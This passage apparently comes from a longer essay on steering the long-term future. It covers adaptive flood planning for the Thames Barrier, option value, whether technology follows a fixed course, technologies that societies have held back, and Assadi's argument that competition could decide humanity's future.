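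The result looks like a metro map, with places to change from one line to another. In an example from Haasnoot and colleagues, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and planners can replace it with any of four actions. Two of these will work for the next century in every scenario. Another will work for only about five years. The fourth will work for a century unless a particular scenario occurs, in which case planners will have to switch. They may still sensibly choose that action if it is cheap, because they know what to watch for and which actions they can switch to.

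Haasnoot and her co-authors tried the method on the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. They defined success as a hundred years with no floods and a freshwater shortage no more than about once in ten years. Their scenarios for 2100 had a national population of 12 to 24 million and a sea level 35 to 85 centimetres higher. They concluded that the existing policy would probably be enough for about 30 years, and that modest improvements could add another ten.

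This exercise shows that people can draw up such a plan, but not that the plan will work. Haasnoot's team call it a tentative test, and they quote an earlier warning that nothing done in the short term can "prove" a planning method. Even watching one plan for decades proves little, because nobody knows how a different plan would have done in the same place.

### The Thames plan

London has had a plan of this kind since 2012. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable steel gates across the river in the east of the city, works with more than 300 kilometres of walls and embankments to keep out storm tides from the North Sea. While preparing the plan, officials reduced their worst-case estimate of the rise in extreme water levels by 2100 from 4.2 metres to 2.7. Defences built to the earlier estimate would have been designed for the wrong worst case. Officials found that their main options all began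 with the same steps until the sea had risen by more than half a metre, so they could raise the existing walls first and choose between the larger projects later.

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, fixes the heights that flood walls must reach but not the deadlines for reaching them. If the sea rises faster than expected, the agency moves the deadlines earlier and keeps the heights the same, according to its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. Officials check indicators such as the condition of the defences every five years and revise the plan every ten, according to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*.

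Staff close the Thames Barrier when they expect a tide to spill over the walls upstream, so they close it more often as the sea rises. Brand and Haigh, in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, put the limit at an average of 50 closures a year, because beyond that engineers would not have enough time for maintenance. Higher walls upstream would let more tides through safely, so staff would close the barrier less often.

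Brand and Haigh's team simulated future barrier closures, accounting for sea level rise, storm surges and tidal cycles that last several years. The results led the Environment Agency to bring forward the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050. The Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* summarises this revision, in which officials also moved the deadline for deciding the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040 to leave more time for planning and construction. They still expected to need an improved or new barrier by 2070.

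The Agency has seven options for the barrier, including upgrading the present one and building new barriers at two sites downstream. Four have very similar balances of costs and benefits, so the Agency has kept all seven open and will reassess them by 2030. Keeping them open has a cost, because officials need rights to the land for every option until they choose one, and land along the estuary is in great demand.

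Up to this point the method worked much as its designers intended. People learned something they had not known in 2012, moved a deadline by 15 years and still had 27 years to raise the walls. On 6 August 2026 the Environment Agency added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). Later that month, however, The Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that officials had told ministers that the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because staff were closing it more often than planned. The officials expected 50 closures a year by 2035. A new barrier would cost at least £20 billion and could take up to 30 years to build.

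If it does take 30 years, work would have to start between 2020 and 2030 to finish in time, so a decision in 2040 would be at least ten years too late. The hydrologist Hannah Cloke had already criticised the plan's "wait-and-see attitude" in e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, pointing out that London got its present barrier 31 years after the 1953 flood. Builders might work faster this time, and raising the upstream walls early would reduce some of the strain on the gates. But the case shows that a trigger has to allow for the time people need to respond as well as the time they need to notice, and in the feedback model both delays do the same damage.

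### What waiting is worth

When the Agency secures land that it may never use, it is paying for option value. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in a 1974 article on whether to develop wild land. A developer who leaves a valley wild can still build a reservoir there later, but building one now is hard to reverse. Arrow and Fisher showed that even someone indifferent to risk should count the loss of that later choice against building now.

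Suppose a government can permanently fix a rule that will turn out to be worth +10 with a probability of 0.6 and −10 otherwise. If it fixes the rule now, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If it waits, at a cost of 1, it will learn which kind of rule it has, and it will then adopt only a good one:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = 5.

Waiting is better, even though the rule looked worth having from the start.

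A rule that the government can repeal may be better still. If a bad rule would do 2 units of damage before the government noticed and repealed it, adopting the rule at once would have an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2, or 5.2. Arrow and Fisher's argument is therefore a reason to prefer choices that people can undo, which doesn't always mean delaying. A trial can also teach people things that waiting would not.

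Doing nothing can also have irreversible effects. A government that waits to learn more about climate change allows people to burn more coal, and some of the carbon dioxide will stay in the air for thousands of years. Waiting keeps options open only if the situation stays much the same and no rival acts first.

### When correction comes too late

In the feedback model, people can always recover from a large deviation. Suppose instead that any deviation beyond 15, in either direction, is irreversible. With immediate correction, the standard deviation is 1, and the system will practically never deviate that far. With a delay of 24 steps, the standard deviation is 5. A deviation beyond 15 is then rare, at about 27 steps in every 10,000, but at least one is almost certain over 10,000 steps. A delay that people could easily tolerate for a century might therefore be fatal over a much longer period.

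Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that people cannot use trial and error on existential risks, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. That is true of the catastrophe itself, but people can learn from smaller events that come before it. Engineers study near misses between aircraft as well as crashes, and a government can count false alarms in its nuclear warning system without waiting for a war. In the model, people should start correcting long before 15. This helps only when a disaster has warning signs that people can recognise, and an entirely new technology might cause a disaster without any.

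Long delays between cause and effect create a similar problem. The sea will go on rising for centuries after the air stops warming, because the deep ocean and the ice sheets respond slowly. If Londoners waited until the water reached an intolerable level before cutting emissions, the sea would still rise much further. They can do better by watching something that changes sooner, such as emissions or temperature, but then they need to understand how it will affect the sea. The longer the delay, the more a feedback system has to rely on prediction.

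A technology may become harder to control while people wait for evidence of its effects. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, whole industries and ways of life depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge mentions a British Royal Commission in the early days of the motor car, whose members thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads. They could have influenced how cities grew around the car, but they had no reason to think about it.

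Collingridge's response to the dilemma, as Haasnoot and her co-authors note, was to recommend decisions that people can correct, extensive monitoring of effects, and flexibility. This means learning about effects sooner and keeping change easy for longer, though neither is always possible. A city can try out a new bus route for a year, but not an underground railway.

The history of leaded petrol suggests that the dilemma does not always hold. Companies began selling it in 1923, and doctors warned within a few years that the lead could poison people. The warnings came early, when change was still easier, but the doctors could not stop the sales. Governments eventually banned leaded petrol for cars despite the industry that had grown up around it. Algeria, the last country to stop selling it, did so in 2021. Correcting the mistake took almost a century, and millions of children breathed in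 lead in the meantime.

### Whether long-run control exists at all

Andrew Stirling and Ian Scoones of the University of Sussex think it is a mistake to talk about controlling the future. In an essay on the COVID-19 pandemic, they argue that in the long run of human affairs "control does not exist" (Stirling and Scoones, 2020). Experts had expected a pandemic for decades, yet governments were unprepared, and their measures often failed or had harmful side effects. Stirling and Scoones think people get their idea of control from machines such as bicycles and light switches, and wrongly extend it to societies. Systems such as transport and public health seem under control until something unexpected happens.

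Much of the disagreement is about what "control" means. Stirling and Scoones define it as "fully achieving the particular intended result, and only this". By that standard, even the Watt governor doesn't control a steam engine, because the engine's speed still varies a little. If control only means reliably moving outcomes toward a goal, health workers controlled smallpox. Stirling and Scoones accept that people can influence events, and they recommend careful observation and "precautionary trial and error", which they would rather call care than control. This is close to what Haasnoot and Collingridge recommend.

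The early months of one pandemic can't show that control never exists, but the point about quiet periods is a good one. A system of monitoring and correction may handle ordinary shocks for fifty years and still fail at the first one of a new kind, so its record is mainly evidence of how it will handle shocks similar to those it has already faced.

Stirling and Scoones also object to the aim of controlling the planet's average temperature, and would prefer governments to act directly to end polluting emissions. The feedback model gives some support to this advice. Temperature responds slowly and varies for natural reasons, whereas officials can measure a country's emissions within a year or two and have direct ways to cut them. But they would still need to watch the temperature to know whether the cuts were enough.

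Adaptive planning has more trouble with their political objection, that promises of control help powerful people stay in power. Someone has to choose the goal, the indicators and the triggers. Under the Thames plan, the Environment Agency accepts that floods will become more frequent in parts of the outer estuary, because higher walls there would protect very few properties. That may be a reasonable use of public money, but a plan that succeeds by the Agency's standards could still fail someone who lives there. Londoners broadly agree that they want to keep the sea out, but people agree much less about what makes a good civilisation, so they will often disagree about whether a change is a deviation or an improvement.

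Adaptive steering therefore answers Stirling and Scoones when people share a goal, can measure their progress and see the results within a few decades. It answers them much less well over the coming centuries, because the people steering will change too. Suppose every generation keeps within 1 unit of its own goal, but its goal differs from its parents' by a random amount with a variance of 1. After 100 generations, the standard deviation of the distance from the first generation's goal is about 10, almost exactly what it would have been if nobody had steered. The first generation would not have controlled where its descendants ended up, though this need not be a failure, since later generations may have good reasons for changing their goals.

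## Whether technology follows a course of its own

Even if every generation had the same goal, people could not steer toward it if technology developed the same way whatever they did. Technological determinists believe that technology follows a largely fixed course and shapes society regardless of what people choose. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend a strong form of this view in *The future of AI is already written*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate every job in the economy. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor despite any barriers people put in its way.

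Some writers argue that technology follows a course of its own because each invention depends on earlier ones. Nobody could have built a telescope before people knew how to grind lenses. Once the earlier inventions exist, they argue, someone soon makes the next one, and there is often only one efficient way to do it. They also argue that nobody can prevent a technology that gives its users a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, because anyone who refuses it falls behind. They expect AI that replaces workers to give this kind of advantage. A cleaner with a better vacuum can still clean only one room at a time, but a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They conclude that full automation will come and people can only hasten it or wait for others to do so.

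People who argue that technology follows a course of its own draw much of their evidence from inventions that two people made at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to extract aluminium, by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through the solution. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. The patent office recorded Bell's as its fifth filing of the day and Gray's as its thirty-ninth.

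Barnett and colleagues also compare societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both irrigated their fields, laid out cities in grids around public squares, used currency, and had kings, tax officials and professional armies.

### Five things that could be fixed

People who say the future of technology is fixed may mean that certain inventions will arrive, that their timing, order or form is set, or that people will use them in a certain way. Someone can believe one of these claims and reject the others.

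Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, for example, is only about whether technologies arrive. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he proposed that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Crossing an ocean by air is one such capability, and many different machines make it possible. The table uses nuclear technology to compare this conjecture with the view of Mechanize's founders.

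| What might be fixed | Example | Mechanize's founders | Completion conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it arrives | Does anyone ever build an atomic bomb? | Fixed, if the advantage is large and quick | Fixed, unless research stops |
| When | Is the first bomb ready in 1945 or in 1975? | People can cause delays | Open |
| In what order | Do power stations come before bombs? | Roughly fixed | Open |
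| In what form | Do reactors run on uranium or thorium? | Roughly fixed | Open |
| How people use it | Do governments drop the bombs or only threaten to? | People may be able to regulate it | Open |

Mechanize's founders therefore leave more room for choice than their image of a stream implies. Even the date of an invention can matter a great deal. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. If nobody had discovered fission for another ten years, no country would have had the bomb during the Second World War.

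### Inventions that people made more than once

Sociologists noticed long ago that inventors often duplicate each other's work. In their 1922 article "Are Inventions Inevitable?", William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, sunspots and the telephone. Robert Merton, another sociologist, had counted 261 by 1961. Merton proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", a line quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. He mentioned the English scientist Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished when he died, which other scientists later made again.

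Barnett and his co-founders quote Merton in support of their view, but Merton was careful about what such cases prove. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) pointed out that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others tried and failed. So nobody knows how many scientists must work on a problem before one of them is likely to solve it within a given time. Merton warned that if a funding agency cuts their number to one or two, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

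A list of duplicate discoveries also can't show how common they are. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that covered whole fields instead of collecting striking cases. In a 1966 survey, 1.2 per cent of scientists reported that someone had beaten them to the result they were working on. Since they were presumably about halfway through on average, Clancy puts the chance of being beaten over a whole project at about 2.5 per cent. In structural biology, more than one team independently worked out the structure of 2.9 per cent of proteins. Among American patents, disputes over who had invented something first affected only about 0.02 per cent.

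More than one person has often pursued the same important invention. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter examined about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970, taken from a Wikipedia list. For 105 of them, more than one person had described a workable idea or seriously tried to build it. For 72, more than one person had succeeded or come close. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of each other.

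The two sets of figures are compatible, because important problems attract more people. In structural biology, the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. If a scientist abandons a project and there is a 2 to 3 per cent chance each year that somebody else will make the discovery, Clancy calculates a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody makes it within twenty years. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, as it might be for an important discovery, this falls to 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that the central parts of human knowledge are fairly robust, but the more peripheral parts are not.

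All of these counts leave out inventions that nobody made. A useful machine that inventors could have built in 1850 but never thought of will not appear on Ogburn and Thomas's list or on Potter's. The inventors on the lists had also mostly learned the same science. Hall and Héroult's independent discoveries show that the aluminium process was within reach of chemists in 1886, but not that a separate civilisation would have developed the same chemistry.

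Wars give better evidence about separation. After the First World War broke out, scientists on each side struggled to get the other side's journals, and the topics of their papers grew less similar every year. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for twenty years. He asked everyone in America who might know the answer, but no one could help. He later learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on similar problems.

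Inventors may also reach the same capability in different ways. Gustaf de Laval built a steam turbine in 1882, and Charles Parsons built one of a different type in 1884. Some inventions have no near-duplicate. Lemley observes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that these often come from an accident or a mistake in an experiment. Their dates are probably the easiest to change, because nobody else was looking for them.

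### Societies that took another route

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* answers Mechanize point by point. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born which of them will be saved. Drago's first examples are societies that had the ingredients for an invention and didn't use them. People in Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but built no carts, although the Maya paved wide, raised roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. In the second century BC the Greeks made a geared device for tracking the heavens, and nobody made anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century AD.

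The wheel is a weaker example than it looks. Some historians think carts were of little use without animals to pull them. Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows and that the Incas had llamas, but a loaded llama may have been better than a cart on steep mountain paths. If so, the Incas chose the efficient option, as Mechanize's founders would expect. The Greek device is harder for the founders to explain, because they believe inventions follow soon after people have what they need to make them.

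A determinist can say that carts reached Mexico in the end. Drago objects that a claim with no deadline is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always ask for more time, and this is a fair objection to the completion conjecture too. But carts reached Mexico because the Spanish brought them, which suggests that a technology needs only one inventor to spread once societies are in contact. Almost all societies are in contact today, so a country that declines to develop a technology is unlikely to delay its arrival for long.

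Another critic of Mechanize argues that small events can send history down very different paths. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but they needed thousands of characters, while European printers needed only a few dozen letters, so printing changed Europe much faster than China. The critic also mentions Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 saw a warning of five incoming American missiles and correctly judged it a false alarm. A colleague of this critic replies that people everywhere eventually adopt whatever serves a purpose best, as printers of Chinese and English have both done with digital type.

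These two views conflict less than they seem to. The colleague is talking about which capabilities people end up with, and accepts that people can still choose who owns a technology and who benefits from it. Petrov's decision concerned the use of missiles that already existed, and it may have prevented a nuclear war.

Drago also argues that Mechanize's founders would not need to recruit engineers if their success were inevitable. They can answer that they are recruiting to make automation come sooner, which is consistent with their view. Drago has a commercial interest as well, since his company, Workshop Labs, builds AI models for individual users.

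### What people have managed to refuse

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, by the research group AI Impacts, covers cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. The table adds some cases that Mechanize's founders discuss.

| Technology | What happened | Large advantage over rivals? |
|---|---|---|
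| Cloning people | Stopped so far | Not for decades |
| Nuclear power | Slowed in some countries, which used other fuels | No |
| Cooling the planet with particles | Delayed so far | Little, since rivals would be cooled too |
| Infecting volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines | Delayed until after the first vaccines | Perhaps, for a vaccine company |
| Nuclear weapons | Not stopped, but few countries have them | Yes |
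| Strong encryption | Not stopped | Yes, for secure communication and trade |

Human cloning is the clearest success in holding back a technology. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but no one is confirmed to have cloned a person. Scientists have made stem cells from cloned human embryos, so people have refused only one use of the technique. Mechanize's founders admit that cloning looks like a real counterexample, but reply that it has been feasible for only about a generation and that any competitive advantage would take many decades to appear. One critic objects that a country with millions of copies of mathematicians like John von Neumann would probably have an enormous advantage. But raising them would take about 25 years, and few governments plan that far ahead.

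The founders say nuclear power declined because countries could burn coal, oil or gas instead. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that, even with these substitutes, some countries have lost between $1 billion and $10 billion a year, and between 1,000 and 10,000 lives a year, by limiting nuclear power. These are large losses, but a country can bear them for decades without a rival conquering it or taking over its markets.

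People have passed up an even larger economic gain by not using geoengineering. Aircraft could spray fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and stop or reverse global warming. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) gives a direct cost of $1 billion to $10 billion a year and a worldwide benefit of roughly $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country would gain at least tens of billions, so it could pay the full cost alone and still profit. No large country has done so because nobody has done enough research to know that the risks are small. Most climate scientists oppose that research, and environmental groups campaign against particular experiments.

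*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) lists human challenge trials as the project's third case study. In these trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease, which can show much sooner whether a vaccine works. British researchers first infected volunteers with the COVID-19 virus in 2021, when several vaccines were already in use. By then the trials could not have made those vaccines available any sooner, so for that purpose the delay had the same effect as a ban.

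These cases show that a large benefit is not always enough to make people adopt a technology, but none of them refutes the claim that people can't forgo one that gives a decisive advantage over rivals. Drago suspects that this claim is circular, because its defenders could say that any technology people gave up was not decisive. To avoid this, they would have to say in advance which technologies are decisive. They have at least said that AI is.

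Nuclear weapons count as a decisive technology by their test, and governments did build them. But only nine countries have them, the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Governments failed to prevent these weapons from being built, but so far they have had some success in controlling their number and use.

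Secrecy can also delay the spread of a valuable technology. China kept nearly all silk production to itself for several centuries after merchants began carrying silk west, though foreigners had good reason to want the method. Britain had less success when it banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, because smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption as a munition, but its controls collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Secrets are probably harder to keep now that people can copy them in seconds.

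A further objection is that all of this evidence comes from a world in which people coordinated badly. Humanity may become better at acting together, perhaps with the help of AI, and a civilisation that could form and carry out intentions could choose among possible technologies. Mechanize's founders do not consider this possibility, and because of it they can't simply assume that the future will resemble the past. But the objection gives no evidence that coordination will improve, and if competition stays as it is, technologies like the atomic bomb will remain very hard to refuse.

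### What control over timing and order is worth

Restrictions can be useful even if they can't prevent a discovery. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that someone will make it, so the average wait is 10 years. If governments restrict the research and cut the chance to 2.5 per cent, the average wait becomes 40 years. Someone will almost certainly make the discovery within a thousand years in either case, but the restrictions delay it by 30 years on average. How valuable the delay is depends on what people do with the time.

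The time can be used to develop protection. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other dangers. This approach, known as differential technological development, is mainly an attempt to control the order in which technologies arrive. It is compatible with the completion conjecture, because people could change the order and still end up with all the same capabilities.

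Suppose people will eventually invent both a new weapon and a complete defence against it. Each year they have the weapon but not the defence, there is a 1 per cent chance of an irreversible catastrophe.

| What people do | Years without a defence | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 18% |
| Delay both inventions by 10 years | 20 | 18% |
| Delay only the weapon by 10 years | 10 | 10% |
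| Bring the defence forward by 15 years | 5 | 5% |
| Develop the defence first | 0 | 0% |

Bringing the defence forward by 15 years cuts the risk by 13 percentage points, although the same two inventions arrive in every row. Delaying everything equally does not reduce the risk unless people use the delay to work on the defence.

The same research often helps people build both weapons and defences, although Drago observes that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. A biologist who learns how a virus escapes the immune system may design a better vaccine, and someone else may use her results to design a more dangerous virus. If work on the defence brings both the defence and the weapon forward by 15 years, the gap between them is still 20 years, and the period of risk is just as long. People also have to recognise the dangerous technology before it arrives, which is hard for the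 reasons Rescher gave.

Drago's best example of success is renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for solar and wind power long before they could compete with coal, and production became cheaper as it grew. This took decades, and fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy, but clean power arrived sooner than it would have without the subsidies. The American government likewise sent people to the Moon well before any company had a reason to. But such efforts can lapse, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972.

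Drago would speed up the development of AI tools that help people work instead of replacing them. These include models that each serve one user, models that small groups can run on their own computers, and very capable systems limited to one field. He thinks these tools have to come soon, because workers can pay for them only while they still earn wages. If Mechanize's founders are right that full replacements will eventually be cheaper, the tools would only postpone automation, but people might use that time to decide who will own the machines and how those without jobs will live.

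*Water Above the Ocean*, written by a determinist who disagrees with Mechanize, makes a similar point using the end of the British Empire as an example. The empire was too expensive to last, so its colonies would have become independent sooner or later. But Canada and Australia became independent gradually and peacefully, while the partition of India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. India still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours.

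## When competition leaves no one in charge

Competition can push people into using a technology few of them want, and over time it can change their whole way of life. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses the spread of farming as its main example. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so farming societies could support more people. As their populations grew, they fought hunter-gatherers over land and tended to win. The hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone lived by farming.

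A small difference in growth can produce this result. Suppose 1,000 farmers live beside 10,000 foragers. If the farmers' numbers grew by 0.1 per cent a year and the foragers' stayed the same, there would be about 20,000 farmers after 3,000 years, but nobody alive at any point would have noticed much change.

Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than foragers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity. A family might have had good reasons to plant crops, especially once its neighbours had done so, but Stone Age people had no way to decide for the whole world.

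Nobody can be sure what these people would have chosen. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi admits that no early farmers left memoirs saying they would rather have kept foraging. Ancient DNA suggests that incoming farmers replaced much of Europe's forager population, which fits his account of how farming spread, but it can't show what anyone preferred. Farming also eventually led to writing and modern medicine, which most people today would not give up. Assadi's question, though, is whether people at the time could have chosen.

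He defines an evolutionary future as one where, because of competition, "the world develops in a direction that almost no one would have chosen". He judges this by the views of those who held power beforehand, since their descendants may well come to like whatever they get. Such a future need not be bad, and not every kind of competition leads to one. For example, people set up elections and markets deliberately, and a compromise that leaves everyone slightly dissatisfied still counts as a choice.

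Assadi describes two ways competition could shape the very long run. If technology stopped improving, the practices that worked best in competition might stay dominant indefinitely. Competition could also change what the competitors want. If digital minds did most of the world's work and employers copied the most productive ones, then after many rounds of copying, these minds might care about little except work. Nick Bostrom has suggested that they could even stop being conscious, if consciousness did not help them compete. In space, the settlers who spread fastest might displace the rest, which is the Darwinian convergence that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe.

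Life in rich countries looks very different from this. People have few children and restrict nuclear power, though neither makes a society more competitive. The economist Robin Hanson calls the present a "dreamtime", in which economies grow faster than populations and people can ignore what would help them compete. Rapid technological change also weakens competitive pressure, because a practice that suits one technology has little time to spread before the next one arrives.

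Neither condition is certain to last. There is probably a best way to do most tasks under the laws of nature, so technology may eventually stop improving. If populations kept growing after that, people would end up near subsistence again. Asked on Hear This Idea why anyone would let that happen, Assadi answers that digital minds would be very easy to copy, so a few people might be enough to cause a population explosion. He is less sure about the argument that groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish, will eventually outnumber everyone else.

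### A government for the whole world

Assadi thinks a world government, strong coordination between many governments, or a strong advantage for defence over attack could prevent an evolutionary future.

A world government would have a monopoly on legitimate force everywhere, as an ordinary state has within its borders. It could ban a practice that helps people compete but leads to a future they don't want, and nobody could gain by moving the practice abroad.

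Governments might form one voluntarily. They already have similar rules on some subjects, such as human cloning, but international bodies can enforce rules only weakly. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries develop civilian nuclear power and can withhold that help from a country that seeks nuclear weapons, but it can't use force. A new religion or ideology might also unite the world. Assadi imagines someone in the year 600 wondering which state would come to control the Middle East and North Africa. That person would have thought of the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam.

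A world government could also come about by conquest, if one country's economy suddenly grew much faster than the others. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 per cent to, say, 95. That figure is too high, because Britain's output rose about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same rise would take a country from 15 per cent to about 76. That might still be enough for conquest, unless the country's rivals had nuclear weapons or sped up at about the same time.

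No state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that did might not last. Life on Earth may have a billion years left, so a government that fell after a million would have prevented uncontrolled competition for only a thousandth of that time. A world government might also decide not to restrain competition, or become a tyranny that no one could escape by moving elsewhere.

### Agreements between rivals

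People sometimes restrain competition without a government to make them. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, were in danger of overfishing. They limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered places, far enough apart that nobody's nets interfered with anyone else's. Each fisher drew a place by lot and then moved along one place each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishers enforced the rules themselves, which was fairly easy because anyone who took a good place out of turn would meet the person whose turn it was.

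Governments have managed something similar with CFCs, the chemicals in old refrigerators and spray cans that damaged the ozone layer. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol they agreed to phase out CFCs, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Countries in the treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, which made staying out costly. Chemical companies also developed substitutes. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that someone was still making one of the banned chemicals. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

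In both cases people could detect cheating, and they lost fairly little by obeying the rules. Neither is likely to hold for the technologies that would matter most in an evolutionary future. For instance, a country that gave up a much more productive kind of worker would lose far more than one that changed its refrigerators.

Sometimes rivals fail to reach an agreement that would benefit both. Assadi takes two explanations from the political scientist James Fearon's work on war, one of which is private information. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. If both believe the first country has a 60 per cent chance of winning, it expects 60 − 10 = 50 from a war, and the second expects 40 − 10 = 30. Both would do better with any peaceful division that gave the first country between 50 and 70.

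But suppose each country knows something about its own forces that the other does not. The first puts its chance of winning at 75 per cent, so it expects 65 from a war and will not accept less. The second thinks the chances are even, so it expects 40 and will not concede more than 60. No division satisfies both, and they may fight although fighting destroys 20 of the 100 they could have shared. They can't always solve this by revealing what they know. To prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike, for example, the United States might have to reveal how to destroy them.

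The other explanation is that countries can't make binding promises, because no court can force a powerful state to keep its word. Suppose both countries agree that the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and divide the territory accordingly. The first country is now stronger, and can use its new land and wealth to demand more. If the second expects this, it may prefer to fight while its chances are still 40 per cent.

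Technology might help with both problems. Assadi mentions cryptographic methods that prove one fact without revealing others, reliable lie detectors, and large deposits that a government would lose if it broke a treaty. Rivals might even build robots together to enforce their agreements, but they would have to trust each other's engineering. In 2015 a programming contest, run with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, invited people to write warhead-verification software that gave false results but looked correct to expert readers. The winning entry changed how much of the data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a real warhead. A country using it could have got credit for dismantling weapons that it still had.

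Some researchers expect advanced AI systems to coordinate almost perfectly, because they could show each other their code and alter themselves to make their promises binding. Assadi doubts that anyone can be confident of this. If the systems resemble today's neural networks, they may understand their own workings little better than people understand their own brains. Technology could also make deception easier.

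Agreement would be easier if people wanted the same things. Much political disagreement may be about facts, and better evidence could reduce it. Greater wealth might also make people less willing to fight and risk what they have. But these effects depend on how people now feel about money, and competition could change those feelings too.

### Safety from rivals

If defence were much easier than attack, people would not need to agree, because each group could live as it liked and more competitive neighbours could not displace it. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life long after farmers took over most of the mainland, because farmers could not easily reach them. Ships eventually ended this protection for most of the islanders, although a few groups still live by foraging.

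In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so completely that nothing can travel between them, which might protect each group from outside competition. People with uncompetitive values might therefore compete hard at first and live by those values once they were safe. They would have to put off what they want for an extremely long time without changing their minds, and the people most willing to wait may also be those who care least about anything except expanding.

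### Putting a number on it

Assadi multiplies the chances that each condition will be absent to get a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He offers no estimates of his own. If someone puts the three chances at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, their product is 0.21. If she also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that extinction or an AI takeover will happen first, she should multiply by 0.8, which gives 0.168.

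The formula makes the strong assumption that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three conditions are absent. Some constitutions and religious practices have lasted for centuries without obviously being the most competitive ones. Accident and imitation, rather than competition or anyone's choice, might therefore shape much of the future. The table shows how much the assumption matters, leaving aside extinction and AI takeover.

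| If all three conditions are absent | If at least one is present | Chance of an evolutionary future |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitable | Never happens | 21% |
| Happens half the time | Never happens | 10.5% |
| Inevitable | Happens one time in ten | 28.9% |

The 21 per cent figure is a lower bound only if the assumption holds. In that case the true figure is probably higher, because a world government could exist and still not restrain competition.

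The bound falls below 1 per cent if a person gives each condition an 80 per cent chance of holding even when the ones before it fail, since 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. Even 80 per cent is a lot of confidence to have in coordination, because the distrust that prevented a world government would probably make treaties harder too. Assadi is right that dismissing an evolutionary future altogether would take unusually confident beliefs.

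A high estimate does not necessarily mean that people should put much effort into prevention. Assadi observes that any reason to think competition overrides people's decisions is also a reason to doubt that our own decisions will stop it.

### The Choice Transition

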